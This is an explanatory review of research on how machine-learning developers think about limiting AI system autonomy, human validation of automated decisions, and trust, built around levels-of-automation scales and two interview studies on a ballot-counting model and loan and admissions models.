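# Developers' attitudes toward limiting the autonomy of AI systems, and their trust in automated decisions

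## What limiting autonomy, human validation and trust mean

Machine-learning models estimate who will repay a loan, score university applicants and help doctors read scans. Developers, the people who design, train or deploy such systems, decide much of what the software can do without a person, and in interviews they often say that a person should check its output first. How firmly they hold that view, and whether they build systems that reflect it, matters to anyone who relies on human oversight as a safeguard. The evidence comes mostly from small interview studies, in which the meanings of words like "autonomy" and "trust" vary.

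Suppose a bank receives an application for a loan of 10,000 euros. From the applicant's income, debts and payment history, the bank's model estimates a 12% chance of default. The bank could show this estimate to a loan officer, who reads it with the rest of the file and decides. The software could instead use the estimate to recommend refusal, which the officer accepts or rejects. It could also send the refusal at five o'clock unless an officer stops it, or send it without involving an officer.

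System autonomy is how much a system decides or does without a person's approval. It differs each time, although the model and its estimate stay the same. When the bank shows the officer a score or recommendation and the officer decides, the bank is using the model as decision support.

Human validation means that a person checks a system's output and can change it before it takes effect. An officer who accepts a recommended refusal without opening the file has formally made the decision but has not validated it. Under the five o'clock rule, validation happens only if somebody looks in time, and the bank's records may not show whether an officer read the file and agreed or never looked at it. A complaints desk that reopens refusals a week later does not validate them, because they have already taken effect. Some scales are looser about timing. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*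 (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, includes a level of autonomy in which users can correct or override automatic decisions afterwards.

### Levels of automation

Engineers graded such arrangements long before machine learning reached banks. The history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The standard account is by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, put the ten levels into plain words. The loan application fits them roughly like this:

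| Level | What the computer does | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The officer works from the file alone |
| 2–3 | Offers a full or a narrowed set of options | The officer picks from a list of possible loan terms |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The software recommends refusal and the officer decides |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves | The refusal goes out when the officer clicks |
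| 6 | Gives a person a set time to veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless an officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The refusal goes out and the officer gets a copy |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked, or only if it decides to | The officer learns of the refusal by looking it up, or when the software flags it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | No one at the bank sees the case |

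The bare estimate of 12% has no row of its own because an estimate is not a suggested action. Parasuraman and colleagues address this by splitting automation into four types (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), and a system can have a different level of each. A model that only reports a default risk automates much of the analysis but none of the decision.

Hornbæk and colleagues point out that a system that decides has to make assumptions about costs and values, which a system that only infers does not. To turn a 12% default risk into a refusal, somebody must choose a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 euros and a default costs it 9,000. Lending then breaks even at a default risk of 10%, since 0.9 × 1,000 equals 0.1 × 9,000, so the bank would refuse the applicant at 12%. This calculation leaves out how a refusal affects the applicant. A developer who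 builds that cut-off into the software has made a value judgement about lending, even if an officer still signs every letter.

Newer scales cover AI agents, programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. If this is right, a model's capability is never by itself a reason to remove the person who checks its decisions.

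The labels on these scales can be misleading. In the version that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts, the agent turns to the "approver" only in specified risk scenarios, so most of its actions go ahead without human review, whereas at level 5 of the older scale a person approves everything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, on which the "consultant" is the AI, called in when a person wants it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while it leads the work. If two developers both say they want a consultant arrangement, one may want the AI to lead the work and the other may want it to help only when asked.

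Both kinds of scale grade the relation between a system and the person who operates or uses it. They leave out the loan applicant, who is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, based on their beliefs, that a system will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, whatever they say they believe about it. Lee and See, engineers at the University of Iowa, made this distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. In their account, attitudes lead to intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, but other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill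 also affect behaviour. For example, a loan officer with eighty files to review in one afternoon may follow a model she distrusts.

Attitudes can be poor predictors of behaviour. In a study that Lee and See report, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire on complacency to measure people's general tendency to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the less complacent. One experimental condition proves little about developers, but it does make it unsafe to infer that someone who says "I don't really trust these models" checks them well. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, describes behaviour rather than attitude.

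Lee and See treat good trust as calibrated, meaning it matches what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Calibration also depends on what a person trusts. Developers tend to speak of accuracy, the share of test cases a model gets right. A loan model that is 95% accurate on 10,000 past applications was wrong about 500 of them. The accuracy figure doesn't show which 500, or how many were defaults the model missed rather than good borrowers it would have refused. If 5% of past borrowers defaulted, a program that approves everyone would also be 95% accurate.

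A developer can have good reason to trust a system's overall accuracy figure but little reason to trust its refusal of a particular applicant. In Lee and See's terms, accuracy is information about performance, or what the automation does. Trust can also rest on process, meaning whether the way the system works suits the situation, and on purpose, meaning whether people are using it as its designers intended. The overall figure doesn't show whether the system's way of working suits an applicant with an unusual income, such as a seasonal worker. Lee and See add, from research on relations between people, that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile.

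Asking developers about trust raises a further problem because trust, as Lee and See define it, requires vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts has something to lose. With a loan model, the developer could lose a working product and a reputation, while the applicant could lose the loan. A developer who says "I trust the model" may therefore be sincerely describing how well it serves the developer's own goals, with no bearing on whether the applicant should trust it.

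### Building a system and using one

Developers also use AI tools that write and test code. The evidence on their attitudes covers them both as builders and as users of AI, and the two roles are easy to confuse. A developer who builds a loan model knows the training data, can change the cut-off and is not the one refused a loan. A programmer who uses a coding agent is in a position more like the loan officer's, because somebody else built the system and the programmer can choose whether to check its output. The programmer is also often the first person to suffer from a bad change.

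*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five autonomy levels for software engineering, from AL0 to AL4, according to how authority is divided between people and AI, and matches each to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Using a common scale makes limits on coding tools and limits on automated decisions about people look more alike than they are. A programmer may let an agent edit files all afternoon and still insist that a loan officer read every refusal. These positions are consistent because the errors affect different people and are not equally easy to undo. Developers' answers about coding tools are therefore weak evidence of how they would limit a system that makes decisions about strangers.

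### What a handful of interviews can bear

Most evidence about developers' reasons comes from semi-structured interviews. The researcher prepares open-ended questions but can follow up on whatever the participant raises, so participants can give reasons that a questionnaire would not have listed. The drawback is that the interview differs somewhat from one participant to the next.

Researchers then usually apply thematic analysis to the transcripts. They label passages with codes, define the codes in a codebook, and group them into themes. *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes a code for passages where a participant wanted the system's autonomy increased or limited under some condition. One participant wrote that a bank should not use the model for fully automated credit analysis, because it might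 behave in unexpected ways, and that its score should be one more input to a human's analysis. The researchers interpreted this as a wish to preserve the user's ability to decide. They may be right, but the participant's stated reason was the risk of unexpected behaviour, and another researcher could have coded the sentence as fear of error.

To guard against idiosyncratic readings, two of the researchers on that team coded the transcripts independently and discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. Brandão, Carbonera and colleagues (2019), in *Mediation Challenges and Socio-Technical Gaps for Explainable Deep Learning Applications*, had three people code the longest interview separately before one of them coded the rest, and later presented the conclusions to the interviewees. Agreement between coders shows only that they interpreted the text the same way. Going back to the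 participants is a better test of what they meant, though people may hesitate to object in a seminar with their colleagues. A diagram of themes can also include ideas that no participant raised. Nunes and colleagues argue that their scheme should include expanding a system's autonomy even if no participant had mentioned it.

Brandão and colleagues based their main analysis on five interviews, and Nunes and colleagues based theirs on eight. Samples this small can show that a reason exists, because it takes only one developer to state it clearly. They can also show how a person's reasons are connected, for instance that someone wants an officer in the loop because the training data came from another country. But they are weak evidence that a reason is absent. If one developer in ten holds a certain view, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of eight randomly chosen interviewees holds it,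 and a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five does.

It is even harder to tell how common a view is. If 55% of all developers wanted human validation, five drawn at random would all want it about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so even a unanimous group of five is only modest evidence of a majority. For a random group of eight to be unanimous equally often, about 69% of all developers would have to want it. Neither team drew its participants at random. Brandão and colleagues recruited inside one research laboratory, and the participants in the other study belonged to one academic program.

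Nunes and colleagues say that qualitative research does not look for the kind of causal explanations that natural science gives. If developers talk more about voters or borrowers after an interviewer asks about them, the question prompted them to do so, and their trust in the model may not have changed. To find out whether thinking about applicants changes trust, a researcher would have to randomly assign developers to think about them or not, then compare how much each group trusts the same model.

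Readers can mistake the number of coded passages on a topic for the number of participants who raised it. The survey that Brandão and colleagues ran before their interviews counts participants (14 of 15 said that solving problems or finding applications motivated them), but their interview charts count codes, and the team warns that such frequencies need careful handling. Talkative participants and longer sessions produce more coded passages, and the interviews by Nunes and colleagues ran from 60 to 99 minutes. Forty passages about limiting autonomy might mean that eight people raised it five times each, or that one person raised it 33 times and seven others raised it once each.

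## Deep-learning researchers and a vote-counting system (2019)

Brandão and colleagues wanted to know how deep-learning researchers think about what their models mean to other people. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and their builders often can't say why a network gave a particular answer. European data-protection rules had started a debate about whether people have a right to an explanation when software uses their personal data. The team reasoned that explaining a system well requires understanding what the explanation means to the person who asked for it.

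Trust and autonomy were side topics in the interviews. The interview guide contains no question about how far participants trusted their models or whether a person should approve the output. Participants commented on these subjects while discussing the system, its development and its users.

### The ballot task

The team invited all the deep-learning experts at an industrial research and development laboratory with more than 60 researchers. Fifteen people, twelve men and three women, agreed to take part and answered a survey about their training, tools and motives. Ten had a doctorate and two more were studying for one.

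From this group the team selected seven people who used Keras, a programming library for building neural networks. Two did pilot tests, after which the team adjusted its procedure, and the other five did the final task and interviews. Four of the five had PhDs, three of whom had at least seven years' experience, and the fifth was a doctoral student with one to three years' experience. A lack of technical experience is therefore unlikely to explain anything they overlooked.

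The task was based on voting in the participants' own country, where people had voted electronically for more than two decades. If the electronic system fails, voters there write their candidates' numbers on paper forms, one digit per square, and officials process the forms by hand. Participants had to imagine joining a team building BackSys, a backup system that would automate this processing. BackSys scans each form, recognises the digits, classifies each vote as valid or invalid, and sends the totals to another system, which produces the final results.

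In the scenario, no person checks the system's readings, so the system was highly autonomous from the start. Participants who wanted human validation had to add it themselves. The participants were also voters, and a general election was approaching, so BackSys would affect them too.

The team asked each participant to build the part of BackSys that recognises handwritten digits. It supplied MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images that people learning deep learning often practise on, and told participants they could ask for other resources. All five used MNIST and none asked about another dataset. The task and the supplied dataset may partly explain the narrow technical focus that followed.

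### First reactions

After handing in their models, participants gave interviews averaging 47 minutes. The interviews had three parts, always in the same order. In the first, the interviewer asked what participants had done when they received the material, how they had approached the task and which aspects of the scenario had caught their attention.

The participants, labelled P1 to P5 in the paper, talked mostly about familiar tools in their answers. P4 called the task "actually a very simple problem", and P5 said he had hardly any work to do because "I had the model in my head." P2 had matched the scenario directly to a tool he already knew. P3 admitted how he had treated the election: "I read the scenario, but I was looking at keywords". The keywords he remembered were MNIST and Keras.

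All five cited accuracy figures to justify their choice of model or judge a solution's quality, and the team coded these passages as "trust in metrics". P4, for instance, said a complete working solution with more than 99% accuracy already existed, and concluded, "So, I don't have to worry." In Lee and See's terms, this is trust based on performance alone.

A model that reads single digits with 99% accuracy would still misread many votes in an election. In the scenario's example, a presidential candidate's number has two digits. If the model's errors are independent, it reads both digits correctly about 98% of the time (0.99² ≈ 0.98), so in a million ballots it would misread about 20,000 votes for president. Some misreadings would produce a number that belongs to no candidate, which makes the vote invalid, and others would give the vote to another candidate. P4's model might do better than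 99% on MNIST, but that wouldn't show how well it reads real ballots.

P1 was the only participant to raise this kind of problem unprompted. He said the way people write digits is "very regional", so MNIST would not be the best choice for an electoral system, and he thought the developers would have to create a new dataset. His remark shows that a deep-learning expert could see a connection between the data and the voters at this stage, but he had still used MNIST for the task.

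The second part of the interview was about the code. It covered the network's structure, how the participant had trained it, and which steps he considered important. The team left this part out of its analysis because the content was too technical to help answer the research question. The omission matters slightly for trust because, under the interview guide, interviewers were to bring up the training metrics if the participant had not, so participants had a chance to discuss measures of performance just before the last part.

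### Questions about use and the people affected

In the third part, the interviewer asked participants what their role on the BackSys team would be and whether they would really choose Keras and MNIST for ballots. The interviewer also asked what the system would do better or worse than the manual process, what doubts voters, political parties or the Supreme Court might have about its behaviour, and what explanations people might ask for.

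The team listed the most frequent codes in the first and third parts, cutting off each list at roughly half the frequency of its top code:

| Rank | First reactions | Use and the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keras, MNIST | Users and other affected people |
| 2 | Simple, easy, familiar | The social scenario |
| 3 | Self-reflection | Data |
| 4 | Reuse of existing models | Challenged by the question |
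| 5 | Abstraction, idealization | Difficult, complex, unknown |
| 6 | Data | Development team and process |
| 7 | Trust in metrics | Tests, guarantees, limitations |
| 8 | The digit-recognition task | Trust in metrics |
| 9 | | Models |
| 10 | | Limits of knowledge |

All five participants struggled with at least one question in this part. When the interviewer asked what behaviour might make people suspicious, P1 paused, tried a few possibilities and said, "To me, it's a black box." He added that with so many ballots going through, it would be hard to see what the system was doing. P3 thought aloud and said he had no answer. P5 asked the interviewer to repeat a question about the most important issues in using deep learning for BackSys. He then named one, capturing what voters had written, and said he couldn't think of any others.

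P2 described a failure in which the candidates' totals look plausible but do not reflect how people voted. He rightly called this "a harder error to trap", since a believable total gives nobody a reason to recount. P1 wanted training data from people of different regions, social conditions and levels of schooling. P4 thought developers could explain how a model works, but found it much harder to explain why it does what it does.

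P2 also worried that the model would learn the mistakes of the people who label training images. He hoped the law of large numbers would reduce the effect, but that helps only if the mistakes are random. If people in one region write a 1 that labellers elsewhere usually take for a 7, a larger dataset will contain more of the same mistake, and candidates with a 1 in their number may lose votes in that region. P1's suggestion of collecting representative data deals with this better, provided somebody labels those digits correctly.

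Brandão and colleagues regard the change from "simple, easy, familiar" to "difficult, complex, unknown" as very strong evidence that participants found the later topics harder. This seems right, but the two parts covered different subjects. Describing how you started a programming task is easier than anticipating a supreme court's doubts, and most people would sound less sure about the second. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that participants came to see the same task differently.

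When the interviewer first asked an open question about what caught the researchers' attention in a scenario about a national election, only P1 raised a problem tied to the voters, although the others were also voters and knew the electoral system well. Brandão and colleagues conclude that a realistic description was not enough to direct these researchers' attention to the social side of their work without an interviewer asking about it.

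### Expecting someone else to deal with it

When the questions turned to the public, participants often mentioned someone else who could help explain the system. P4 said that, as project manager, he would probably ask somebody from marketing, sales or another division who understood a bit of statistics to help the audience follow his explanation. He also thought that the project leader should work out how the different parts of the system fit together. P5 guessed that "somebody must be able to explain this". P3 was less patient: "How annoying to explain this to a lay person, isn't it?"

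Brandão and colleagues made this recurring "someone" central to their conclusions. They call such people mediators, because participants expected them to connect the technical work with the people it affects. The team found that participants preferred to leave these questions to others, although the participants could talk at length about technical matters.

The mediators would have very different powers. A colleague from sales who explains the system to the public could not correct a misread vote. A project leader could change the design but would not normally look at individual ballots, so neither would provide human validation.

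P5 came closest to proposing this. He suggested that the model report the number it read and its confidence in it, and that "someone would be responsible for accepting the ballot or not, given the uncertainty". Suppose the model reads a digit as a 7 but gives a 1 almost as high a score. A checker who sees both scores and the scanned form has reason to look carefully and may be able to tell what the voter wrote.

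The proposal doesn't specify how many ballots people would check or what they could do with them. If someone has to accept every ballot, the backup saves less of the work of counting by hand. Under selective review, where checkers see only the doubtful ballots, they will miss those the system misreads with high confidence. P5 also mentioned accepting or not accepting a ballot, but not correcting a reading. Checkers who could only reject a doubtful ballot would prevent a false reading but discard the person's vote, so they would need to be able to enter the right digit to save it.

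P2 suggested that the team could deliver a confidence value along with the computed votes, or that he could collect digit images similar to a disputed one and have someone decide whether they matched. He offered the second idea as a way to help users trust BackSys. Such a check might settle a complaint, though perhaps too late to change the vote.

These suggestions are evidence that experienced developers can think of human validation without anyone proposing it. They are weaker evidence that the developers firmly wanted to limit autonomy. P5 began with "I guess", and the paper describes no participant who said that BackSys must not run without a checker. The interviewer had also asked what participants would expect from the rest of the team, so they were bound to mention colleagues.

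Brandão and colleagues compare the wider problem with an old one in software engineering. Developers who leave usability for later tend to produce software that is hard to use. The team thinks explanations will suffer in the same way if developers leave them to someone else. The developers may already have trained the model on the wrong handwriting by the time a colleague from sales has to reassure voters.

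### Whether trust fell

Nunes and colleagues compare the deep-learning researchers with their own participants and write that the researchers "initially" expressed high trust in the model, its metrics and its data. Readers could take this to mean that trust fell once the interviewer raised the social consequences. That is a natural way to summarize interviews that began with "I don't have to worry" and ended with talk of black boxes.

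The codes give it little support. Only two codes, data and trust in metrics, were among the frequent themes in both parts. In most categories, Brandão and colleagues found a reversal, with one code dominating the first part and another the last, but they found none in trust and one other category.

The code rankings don't show that trust held steady either. A code's rank depends on how much participants said about everything else, and a count of passages doesn't measure how strongly they believed what they said. The trust category also included both participants' own trust and other people's. In the first part, participants mostly gave accuracy as a reason for their own choices, while later they often gave it as a reason for the public to trust the system.

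P1, for example, would tell anyone who asked about reliability that he had gathered all the data and reached the best possible accuracy. P4 would concentrate on metrics because he assumed that users wanted to know how far they could trust the model, not how it worked. P5 compared the problem with opinion polls, suggesting that people who accept the margins of error printed in newspapers might accept this too. Brandão and colleagues conclude that metrics were the participants' link to the public. The researchers do not report whether P1, P4 or P5 had come to trust the model less over the previous half hour.

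Participants had first judged a digit recogniser on a familiar dataset, but they were now also being asked to trust a system that counts votes. P5 said that an electronic voting system needed "nothing less than 100%", then admitted that it was hard to imagine a model that was always right. He settled on at least 99.9999%, or whatever it would take to get no more than one vote wrong. One error per million would still mean about 50 errors among 50 million votes for president, so his improvised figure would exceed his limit of one wrong vote in a large election. But his reasoning was sound. A developer can believe throughout the interview that a model is 99% accurate and still decide that 99% is far too low for an election.

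Some later remarks do express doubt. P3 said that the theoretical guarantees of statistical learning are not very strong without massive amounts of data, and that many people wrongly believe a model will solve problems by itself. But he may have held both opinions for years. The interviews therefore give better evidence that participants struggled with questions about the public and passed them to others than that they lost trust in the model.

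### Research incentives and the participants' response

All five treated the social meaning of deep learning as a problem to solve during product development, not as a research topic for themselves. Brandão and colleagues looked for an explanation in what the field rewards, and noticed that participants drew mostly on sources within machine learning. P1, for instance, described finding a newly published technique online and adapting its code to his own data.

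For evidence outside the laboratory, the team turned to a popular deep-learning textbook by François Chollet. He recommends gaining real-world experience through competitions on Kaggle, a website where companies publish data and offer prizes for the best models. One competition in August 2018 came from the lender Home Credit, which mentioned in its description people with little or no credit history and the untrustworthy lenders who exploit them. But the evaluation centred on how well a model's predicted probabilities matched the recorded outcomes, so competitors could improve their scores without thinking about borrowers.

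Similarly, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found in *Model Cards Revisited* that Model Cards, short standard documents that describe a trained model, stress capability and reliability but neglect user autonomy, explainability and fairness. This is evidence of what developers write down, and their reasons may differ.

The incentives explanation is plausible, but the interviews don't test it. No participant quoted in the paper said that competitions or publications had led him to ignore voters, and Brandão and colleagues present the wider gap as a conjecture. The division of labour in an industrial laboratory might also explain the answers. A researcher whose employer has project managers and a sales department may be accurately describing who would talk to the public. If so, rewarding researchers for working on social questions would change less than involving them directly in those conversations.

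The team proposed three questions for future research: whether training datasets represent the reality of an application's users, whether datasets can be transferred from one context of use to another, and whether what a model has learned can be transferred too. All three apply to the ballot task, and P1 had doubted in his first answers that MNIST would be suitable for voters. Even if the answers to these questions were favourable, a checker would still be useful, but would have fewer errors to find.

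When the team presented its conclusions to the participants, without identifying who had said what, one responded, "I was not aware at all about my biased vision", and said that technical aspects had driven all his answers. His reaction supports the team's account of what he had focused on. It isn't evidence about whether his trust in the model had fallen, and it comes from only one of the five participants.

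Brandão and colleagues warn that their results don't generalise to other developers. The sample was small and came from a single laboratory. Nobody was going to deploy the system, so participants risked nothing by overlooking a voter. The team also questioned only technical people and did not ask voters what they would want to know. The questions always came in the same order, so tiredness or the preceding discussion of code could have affected the later answers.

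The team adds that the interview changed the participants, so even the same five people would answer differently a second time. This makes it harder to learn what developers believe about oversight. P5 brought up a ballot checker only after the interviewer had asked about the system's use, and the paper doesn't report whether he would have included one in a system he was building.

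## Developers designing loan and admissions models (2022 to 2024)

In the ballot study, the interviewer brought up the public only after the developers had finished their models. Nunes and colleagues instead showed eight developers a summary of ethical principles before asking them to design a system that scores applicants for loans or university places. Nearly all of the eight wanted a person involved in the decision.

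The team first published the study as *Using model cards for ethical reflection* (Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), then published a longer version in 2024. One of the researchers also used the sessions for a master's dissertation, *Evaluating the Extended Metacommunication Template as an epistemic tool* (Barbosa, 2022), whose appendix reproduces the participants' instructions. These instructions differ from the description in the 2024 article on one important point.

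### The design sessions

The participants, labelled P1 to P8, were graduate students in computer science at one Brazilian university. They were not the people labelled P1 to P5 in the ballot study. Seven had developed machine-learning systems professionally, while P3, the only woman, had only academic experience. All but one said they were interested in the ethics of machine learning, though most had never discussed it on a real project.

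Each participant joined two video calls at least a day apart, designing a loan system in one and an admissions system in the other. They recorded one design in a Model Card and the other in a form called the Extended Metacommunication Template. The team randomized the order of tools and scenarios, so that four participants filled in the Model Card for loans and four for admissions.

In the first call, the interviewer asked about the participant's background, including whether ethical problems in software interested them and whether they had ever come across a program they considered unethical. In each call, participants read the design brief and the ethical principles, and the interviewer explained the form. Participants thought aloud as they filled it in. They imagined the data, the metrics and the finished system, without training a model. Afterwards, the interviewer asked how the form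 had influenced their ethical reflection.

In the 2024 article, Nunes and colleagues describe both scenarios as decision support and say the loan system was to provide a risk assessment. But the loan brief that Barbosa reproduces puts the participant in charge of a team building a system that decides whether to authorize each loan, with the aim of maximizing the company's expected profit. Only the admissions brief left the decision to people, with a selection committee using the system's grades to choose students. Participants who wanted a bank employee to decide on loans were therefore departing from their brief, whereas wanting a committee to choose the students only repeated what the admissions brief said.

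The ethical principles, taken from medical ethics, were autonomy, beneficence (doing what is best for the patient), non-maleficence (not harming the patient) and justice (giving patients in similar circumstances equally good treatment). According to the summary, respecting autonomy means letting people reach their own conclusions and respecting those conclusions even when one disagrees. Participants were free to ignore the principles.

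Mitchell and colleagues proposed Model Cards in 2019 so that other developers, policymakers and affected people could judge where a trained model works and where it may fail. A card has nine sections:

- Model Details
- Intended Use, including uses the developers rule out
- Factors, such as the groups of people or conditions for which performance may differ
- Metrics
- Evaluation Data
- Training Data
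- Quantitative Analyses
- Ethical Considerations
- Caveats and Recommendations

Developers are supposed to complete a Model Card once a model exists, but Nunes and colleagues used it as a design tool to see what developers would think about as they filled it in. Only one participant, P1, had known about Model Cards beforehand, and he had never used one in development.

The two coders started with the transcripts and cards of P3 and P4, merged their separate lists of codes, and ended up with ten categories. Because the study was about ethics, they set aside most codes without ethical content. The results therefore show which ethical topics came up, but not how much time participants spent on accuracy or other technical matters.

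### What participants wanted a person to do

Seven of the eight said that the system's autonomy should be limited. While thinking aloud about caveats, P2 said, "Have a person to evaluate, do not trust a computer." P3 wrote that the model should give the bank a risk value for each client, but "should not decide whether the loan will be granted or not". P6 wrote that the model could assist an employee's decision but should not be the bank's only resource for approving or denying a loan.

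All three were working on the loan system, which the brief described as fully automated, so they were rejecting part of their instructions. Their remarks are therefore better evidence of a real preference than the article's description of the brief would suggest. They were still speaking hypothetically, and no client was waiting for the system.

The admissions remarks are harder to interpret. P4 wrote that the result of the selection should not depend solely on the model's grade. A university could follow that rule without involving a person, for example by adding an exam mark to the grade and admitting the applicants with the highest totals. P1 first wrote that a committee would assign the final grade manually, then changed "assign" to "calculate". If the committee only combines scores that the model produced, it isn't validating them. P8 wanted the output to go through "someone's manual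 monitoring", which is closer to human validation, but didn't say whether the monitor could change a grade.

P5 was the only participant who wanted to increase the system's autonomy. He proposed that the university first spend two years using the model's output together with the opinions of human evaluators, and checking whether the model worked well. If it did, "perhaps in the following year we can use only the model." He also said he was always a bit uneasy about making something completely automated. Nunes and colleagues think he interpreted the brief as asking for a fully automated system and then said that this went against his own beliefs.

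P5 would use human validation to collect evidence about the model, and this plan is the only proposal in the article with a condition for removing the person. It would need more detail to work. If evaluators see the model's grade before they form an opinion, it may influence them, and their agreement will make the model look better than it is. Two years is also too short to see how most admitted students do in a three- or four-year degree, and the university would never find out how the rejected applicants would have done. The trial would mostly measure whether the model's grades match the evaluators' judgments, including any prejudices in them.

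Seven participants also made at least one remark about having another person validate the system's decisions. Nunes and colleagues don't identify the one who didn't, so this may not be the same group of seven. The researchers count several arrangements as validation. P3 and P6 described decision support, in which an employee decides and the score is one input, while P8 described someone monitoring the system's output.

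### Counting the passages

The article's counts separate what participants said from what they wrote in the card:

| Subject of the passage | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a development choice was ethical | 22 | 4 |
| How much autonomy the system should have | 13 | 7 |
| Ethical principles (three categories combined) | 31 | 12 |
| Consequences to avoid | 14 | 2 |
| The participant's own values | 8 | 6 |
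| People affected by the system | 9 | 0 |
| The system as an agent | 9 | 0 |
| Responsibility for the system | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 31 |

Nunes and colleagues call limiting autonomy the most frequent category in one place and undesired consequences the most frequent in another, but neither has the most passages in these figures. A more detailed chart, which splits the categories into individual codes, supports the claim about autonomy, with 18 passages on limiting it, 16 on undesired consequences and two on increasing autonomy. Another chart shows the number of spoken passages per participant, and these add up to 117, not 111.

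The discrepancies are small, but so is the gap between 18 and 16. A sentence can also count more than once, as when the coders gave two codes to a written warning by P1. The number of people who wanted to limit autonomy, seven out of eight, is more informative than the code's rank.

Participants put 35% of their passages about autonomy in writing (7 of 20) and said the rest aloud, compared with 20% of all other passages in writing (24 of 122). Most participants were evidently comfortable putting on record that a person should be involved. This may be because such a recommendation gives work to the bank or university and reveals nothing unflattering about the developer's own choices. With so few passages, that is only a guess, but it fits what participants left out of their writing.

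### What stayed out of the Model Cards

While listing the data for his loan model, P2 said aloud that asking for applicants' addresses was "a little unethical", but he included them anyway. In the card, he wrote that the model might use a spurious relation between address and income to refuse clients, but he didn't mention his ethical doubts about asking for the address. A reader would still learn about the main danger, so the card left out less than the coding suggests.

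P3's card is more misleading. She told the interviewer that she had removed applicants' age because using it was unfair, but her finished card still listed age among the dataset's variables. Under Ethical Considerations, she wrote that the model would treat all clients equally and consider only economic factors. Somebody relying on the card could train a model on age without learning that P3 had objected to using it.

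Nunes and colleagues conclude that participants didn't record the options they had rejected as unethical. The coding partly supports this, since no written passage was about an unethical development choice. But P2 had kept the address as a feature, and P3's card still listed age. An objectionable feature still in the design matters more to anyone who reuses the model than an idea that was discarded.

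P8 reasoned that he could not use race as an input to the admissions model, but that it might still have an indirect effect. Applicants from a lower social class may have had to work while at school, and their grades may have suffered. He left this out of the card. A selection committee member would need to know it, because an applicant's job might partly explain a low score. Such omissions weaken the human validation that participants were recommending, because the person checking the output knows less about its likely errors than the developer did.

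Participants also wrote almost nothing in the cards about the people affected by the systems. The article's results section reports no written passage about them, although its discussion mentions one. Participants talked about them most in the interview after the task, when asked which affected people might benefit from the finished document. P6 had thought of parents with a bad credit history who obtain a loan by using their child, who has just started work.

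Nunes and colleagues suggest that the sections of the Model Card may not draw developers' attention to affected people. However, under the original guidance for the Ethical Considerations section, developers should try to identify who might be harmed. Nunes and colleagues say participants could read the original descriptions, but in the form that Barbosa reproduces, the Ethical Considerations section has a single line inviting ethical considerations about the model. A fuller form might have led participants to write more about applicants.

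At the end, all the participants said they had not left out anything they thought relevant. The researchers take this as a sign that the omissions were conscious choices. But a participant who had forgotten an earlier remark, or thought the card already covered it, would have given the same answer. The researchers also suggest that the form may not suit such information, or that people are reluctant to commit to sensitive decisions in writing. Because they had asked participants to think aloud, the researchers expected them to say more than they typed, but they also expected the final conclusions to appear in the cards.

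Participants often said "I" when they talked, but on the cards they wrote mostly in the passive voice or made the model the subject of the sentence. P8, for instance, wrote, "It is recommended to have a step for manual revision/monitoring/evaluation". Only P1 wrote in the first person, describing how he would score applicants' achievements. Nunes and colleagues, citing the linguist Robin Lakoff, point out that the passive voice can be a way to dodge responsibility.

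It is also a common habit in technical documents, so it is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The more practical problem for a bank or university is that P8's sentence doesn't specify who does the checking, when, or what they can change. With "I recommend a manual check", P8 would take responsibility for the advice but still leave out those details.

### The same developers writing in the first person

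The project's other form, the Extended Metacommunication Template, was designed to make it harder for developers to leave themselves out. It comes from semiotic engineering, a theory that treats software as a message from its designer to its users. The designer answers 19 questions as "I" and addresses the user as "you". The questions cover a project from analysis and design to monitoring after release, and include "What have I designed for you?" and "For what purposes do I not want you to use the system?" The designer is also asked what they have built in to prevent undesirable uses and how the system affects people who never use it.

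Barbosa analysed how the eight participants used this form. His participant numbers may not match the article's, because the one person without an interest in ethics is P8 in the dissertation and P6 in the article. Remarks under the same label in the two texts may therefore come from different people.

Some answers were more specific about who decides. Barbosa's P7, working on admissions, addressed the committee members directly and described a system designed to make clear that their decision mattered most. Unlike P8, whose Model Card made a passive recommendation, P7 named the people who decide and described something the designer had done to support them. However, the brief had already given the committee the role of deciding.

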